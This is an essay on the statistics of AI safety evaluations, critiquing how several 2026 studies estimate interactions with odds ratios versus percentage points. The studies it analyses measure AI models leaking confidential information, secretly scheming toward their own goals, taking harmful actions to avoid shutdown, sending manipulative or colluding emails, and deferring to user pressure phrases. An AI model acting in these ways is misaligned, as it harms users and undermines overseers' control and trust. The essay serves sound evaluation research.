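In 74 of the 253 combinations of AI model and environment, no run misbehaved. Ordinary logistic regression cannot estimate a finite intercept for such a combination. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of AI models that use software tools, had this problem with three AI models that never caused harm, so its regression dropped them and used 174,928 observations from the other 27. In that regression, the odds of a violation were 11.5 times as high with a neutral prompt as with an ethical prompt, but this estimate applies only to AI models that sometimes misbehave.

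Järviniemi and colleagues kept all their combinations by using a Bayesian prior, which makes the estimates finite and pulls each factor's effect toward zero. But a combination with no misbehavior provides almost no information about odds ratios. It provides more about changes in percentage points, because if an AI model never misbehaves under any setting, no factor can have changed its misbehavior rate by much.

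### Tests that found no interaction

Järviniemi and colleagues ran one exploratory test for interactions, which asked whether the prospect of success has a larger effect on an AI model's misbehavior when the model has been given a goal, when nobody reviews its actions, or when it receives particular instructions about how to reason. They found nothing significant and did not investigate further because estimates of interactions are less precise, many interactions would probably average out across AI models and environments, and interactions are probably smaller than the effects of single factors.

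The first reason is sound, and their sampling made the problem worse because they set the factors independently but not evenly. Misbehavior could succeed in 85% of runs, and the AI model had a stated goal in 89%, so only 1.65% of runs (0.15 × 0.11) met neither condition. That is about 41 runs for an average combination of AI model and environment, which is too few to estimate the interaction precisely.

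The other two reasons are weaker. An interaction that is positive in some environments and negative in others averages out in the pooled data, but it still matters in each environment. Whether interactions are smaller than single effects depends on the scale. In the invented experiment, the 14-point second difference is larger than the threat's 6-point effect when there is no goal conflict.

The test also covered only one factor, and that factor had small effects throughout the study. The paper reports no test of whether a threat and a goal conflict interact, but other researchers could test this using the published transcripts.

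The study's results contain a large interaction between goal conflict and environment. In one environment, a user asks the AI model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of runs overall, but almost never without a goal conflict. Three quarters of runs had a conflict, so the failure rate in those runs must have been about 71%. In another environment, where the model could leak information, it never misbehaved in 1,076 runs, so a goal conflict had little or no effect there.

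A single odds ratio for goal conflict hides this difference. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out the chip-purchase environment and three others in which the misbehavior was ambiguous, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the AI models. They also note that AI models often failed to send the email because they asked the user for clarification, which may be harmless.

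They also checked how well their regressions predict behavior. For a few combinations of AI model and environment, they ran the same settings 30 times to estimate the true rate of the behavior at each. They used these rates to estimate how much of the variation any regression could explain. A regression with extra factors specific to each environment explained about half of that explainable variation on average, and the twelve-factor regression often explained much less. Missing product terms could account for part of the shortfall, but so could a wrong curve or an unrecorded cause. In one case, they suspect the unrecorded cause was the random choice of which transcripts the AI model had to review. Large interactions are therefore possible, but this result does not show that there are any.

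Other researchers have treated a nonsignificant product term as support for leaving it out. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested whether a Chinese prompt affects state-aligned framing differently in image-describing AI models from China than in those from elsewhere. The product term was not significant (p = 0.187), which the paper takes as support for additive effects. Without the term, the odds ratio for a Chinese prompt was 3.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.20 to 4.20. With the term, the odds ratio applies to AI models of only one origin, and the interval widens to 3.04 to 7.04. The effect of a Chinese prompt could therefore still differ considerably between the two groups.

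Jaipersaud and Creager have more direct evidence that effects can add up in log odds, because they measured log odds without counting runs. They had the AI model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct give a one-token answer choosing between protecting a goal and avoiding a harm, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The model calculates these probabilities from internal scores called logits. The difference between the two answers' logits is the log odds of the harmful choice, so they did not have to assume a logistic curve.

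The sum of a score for the importance of the goal and a score for the severity of the harm explained over half of the variation in choices not used to fit the regression. This is a good reason to use log odds for one-token choices by this AI model, but a weaker one for open-ended runs, where the rate of harmful actions also depends on whether the AI model reaches a decision.

### Opposite signs in published counts

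The counts from Järviniemi and colleagues also show that the two measures of interaction can disagree in real data. Two of their environments use the same email assistant. In one, it can leak information about an espionage operation to someone posing as the US Department of Justice. In the other, it can leak information in response to a solicitation. The other factors varied in the same proportions in both. These are the results for two AI models:

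| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Justice Department request | 3.2% (130 of 4,031) | 77.0% (1,421 of 1,846) |
| Solicitation | 11.6% (361 of 3,115) | 89.0% (2,285 of 2,567) |
| Change | +8.4 points | +12.0 points |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Changing the request raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's leak rate by 3.7 percentage points more than GPT-4o's (the table's figures are rounded). The standard error of this second difference is 1.3 points, so it is 2.8 standard errors above zero. The interaction coefficient is −0.48 with a standard error of 0.13, or 3.6 standard errors below zero. A researcher could therefore report a highly significant result that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more sensitive to the type of request, measured in percentage points, or an even more significant result that it is less sensitive, measured in log-odds.

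Both AI models leak more in response to the solicitation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaks more in both environments, so the interaction can be removed by a change of scale. The counts support those two statements, but they don't establish which AI model is more sensitive to the solicitation. This example is atypical because the two AI models' leak rates start near opposite ends of the scale. The interaction coefficient also compares two AI models, so unmeasured differences between runs could have produced some of it.

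### Coefficients for factors coded −1 and +1

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* tested how pressure from a user affects six AI models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. One factor is the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI model receives before the user's message. It tells the AI model either to put accuracy first or to please the user. The other four factors are phrases that the user may add:

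- Directive control demands obedience.
- Personal derogation questions the AI model's competence.
- Conditional approval promises trust and continued use in return for the preferred answer.
- Reality denial tells the AI model to accept the user's account of the facts.

The experiment ran all 32 combinations and recorded two outcomes, factuality (choosing the correct answer) and deference (giving in to a wrong answer the user suggests). The regressions include the product of the system prompt with each phrase, but no products of two phrases.

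The paper's main stated aim is to estimate average marginal effects, but its tables contain only log-odds coefficients and significance stars. They omit the intercepts, so readers cannot recover the rates or the second differences.

Readers also have to convert the coefficients, because the paper codes its factors as −1 and +1, with accuracy-first prompts as −1 and pleasing prompts as +1. If d is a phrase's coefficient and e is the coefficient on its product with the system prompt, adding the phrase changes the log odds by 2(d − e) under the accuracy-first prompt and by 2(d + e) under the pleasing prompt. The difference between these changes, 4e, is the interaction coefficient in 0/1 coding.

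Here are two examples from the paper's tables:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro: effect of reality denial on deference | GPT-5: effect of conditional approval on factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Published coefficient on the phrase (d) | +0.103 | −0.489 |
| Published interaction coefficient (e) | −0.537 | −0.390 |
| Odds ratio under the accuracy-first prompt | 3.6 | 0.82 |
| Odds ratio under the pleasing prompt | 0.42 | 0.17 |
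| Interaction coefficient with 0/1 coding | −2.15 | −1.56 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, reality denial makes deference more likely under the accuracy-first prompt and less likely under the pleasing prompt. Because this is a crossover, the interaction has the same sign in percentage points as in log-odds, whatever the missing intercept is. The phrase's own coefficient (+0.103, not significant) is half the average of these two large, opposite effects, so a reader who looked only at that coefficient would wrongly think that reality denial had little effect.

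The paper says that the system prompt can suppress the effect of some phrases, but these coefficients imply that the prompt reverses the effect of this one. The interaction is highly significant (p < 0.001), but the paper does not test the phrase's effect separately under each prompt, which is necessary to establish the reversal.

For GPT-5, conditional approval lowers the odds of a correct answer under both prompts, and by a larger factor under the pleasing prompt. Whether it also lowers the share of correct answers by more percentage points under that prompt depends on a missing baseline, the share of correct answers under the accuracy-first prompt without conditional approval. The coefficients imply that, without conditional approval, the log odds of a correct answer differ by 3.14 between the two prompts, averaged over the other three phrases. The table below shows the results for two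 possible baselines.

| Assumed baseline | Effect under the accuracy-first prompt | Effect under the pleasing prompt | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.9 points | −21.8 points | −19.8 points |
| 50% | −4.9 points | −3.4 points | +1.5 points |

The pleasing prompt makes conditional approval much more damaging at the higher baseline but slightly less damaging at the lower one, because GPT-5 would then already get 96% of answers wrong under the pleasing prompt. The interaction changes sign at a baseline accuracy of about 59%. GPT-5 probably does better than that on ordinary questions, but the reality denial phrase sharply reduces its accuracy, so the sign could differ between questions with and without it.

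The −1/+1 coding can also make an interaction look negligible. The paper describes the effects on deference in the smaller Qwen3 AI models as nearly additive, because the interaction coefficients are close to zero and rarely significant. The interaction coefficient for conditional approval in Qwen3-14B, for example, is +0.143. Multiplying it by 4 gives 0.57, so the phrase's odds ratio is 1.8 times as large under the pleasing prompt. The estimate is not significant, but it is too large to count as evidence of additivity.

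The missing marginal effects would have been easy to calculate. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) also fits logistic regressions to the behavior of AI models, but reports average marginal effects in percentage points.

The overall rate published next to an odds ratio may not be the right baseline for converting it into a change in probability. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between AI models that ran competing vending businesses in a simulation. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65. This odds ratio comes from a regression with an intercept for each sender, so it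 describes the change for a given sender. It raises the rate of a sender at 2% by 1.3 percentage points, and that of a sender at 40% by 12.4 points. Applying it to the overall rate of 12.6% gives 19.2%, but that isn't necessarily the rate across the whole collection.

### Changes from a single baseline

Reporting percentage points doesn't solve the problem if every change starts from the same baseline. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models take harmful actions to finish a task or avoid being shut down. They tested five factors on the model Qwen3-235B, changing one at a time.

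In an experiment described in the paper's appendix, the baseline rate of misbehavior is 79.7%, so a change can raise it by at most 20.3 percentage points but lower it by up to 79.7. This asymmetry affects which factor looks most important. Telling the AI model to maximize overall welfare lowered the rate by 22.9 points, while weakening the environment's resistance to harmful actions raised it by 13.8. In log odds, however, the second change is larger (1.30 against 1.09).

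*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) has a similar ceiling in its results. It uses 400 scenarios with four factors to study scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Giving the AI models an explicit long-term goal sharply raised the scheming rates of all five tested. If pressure added fewer percentage points with that goal than without it, the ceiling alone could explain the difference.

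Changing one factor at a time also cannot reveal an interaction, but Wang and colleagues infer one by comparing two experiments. In the appendix experiment, the environment blocks harmful actions ("high feedback"), and lowering the stakes reduced misbehavior by 11.3 points. In their main factor experiment, the environment only warns the AI model ("medium feedback"), and lowering the stakes increased misbehavior by 17.9 points. They suggest that feedback changes the effect of the stakes. If so, the interaction would hold on any scale, because the effect reverses direction (a crossover).

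However, both experiments also tested high stakes with each of these levels of feedback, and their results disagree:

| Stakes | Feedback | Appendix experiment | Main factor experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 79.7% | 64.1% |
| High | Medium | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| Low | High | 68.4% | not run |
| Low | Medium | not run | 88.2% |

The two experiments used the same AI model and the same stated settings, but their rates differ by 15.6 percentage points in the first row and 20.5 in the second. The paper's main comparison used 400 runs per AI model. If each rate here also came from 400 runs, the larger gap would be over seven standard errors. The main comparison also used high stakes and medium feedback, and Qwen3-235B misbehaved in 86.4% of its runs.

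Something other than the listed factors must have changed, and its effect is as large as that of the stakes. With the high-stakes rates from the opposite experiment, lowering the stakes increases misbehavior by 4.3 points with high feedback and reduces it by 2.6 points with medium feedback. Both effects change sign when the rates are swapped, so these data are not good evidence that stakes and feedback interact. The same problem affects the paper's claim that the instruction to maximize welfare is protective with high feedback and harmful with medium feedback. To test either claim, the researchers would need to run all four cells in one experiment.

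Experiments that add factors one after another have a different problem, because they can't separate a later factor's effect alone from its interaction with earlier ones. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put three AI models in a simulation where they compete for points, and increased the pressure in steps. A higher target raised its measure of misbehavior by 9.3 points on average. Adding a rule that models below the target would be eliminated brought the increase to 29.3 points, while a history of losing and a message of blame added nothing further. The paper concludes that the threat of elimination is what matters. But it added that threat only after raising the target, so the extra 20 points could come from the threat alone or from an interaction with the higher target. The last two additions might also have had an effect if they had come first.

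The design of *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) avoids these problems. The paper measures how often AI models leak personal data under all four combinations of recipient (a human or an AI agent) and message format (ordinary text or JSON). It says that the combination of an AI agent and JSON captures the interaction, but the leak rate for that combination also includes the separate effects of the recipient and the format. Both measures of interaction have to be calculated from all four leak rates.
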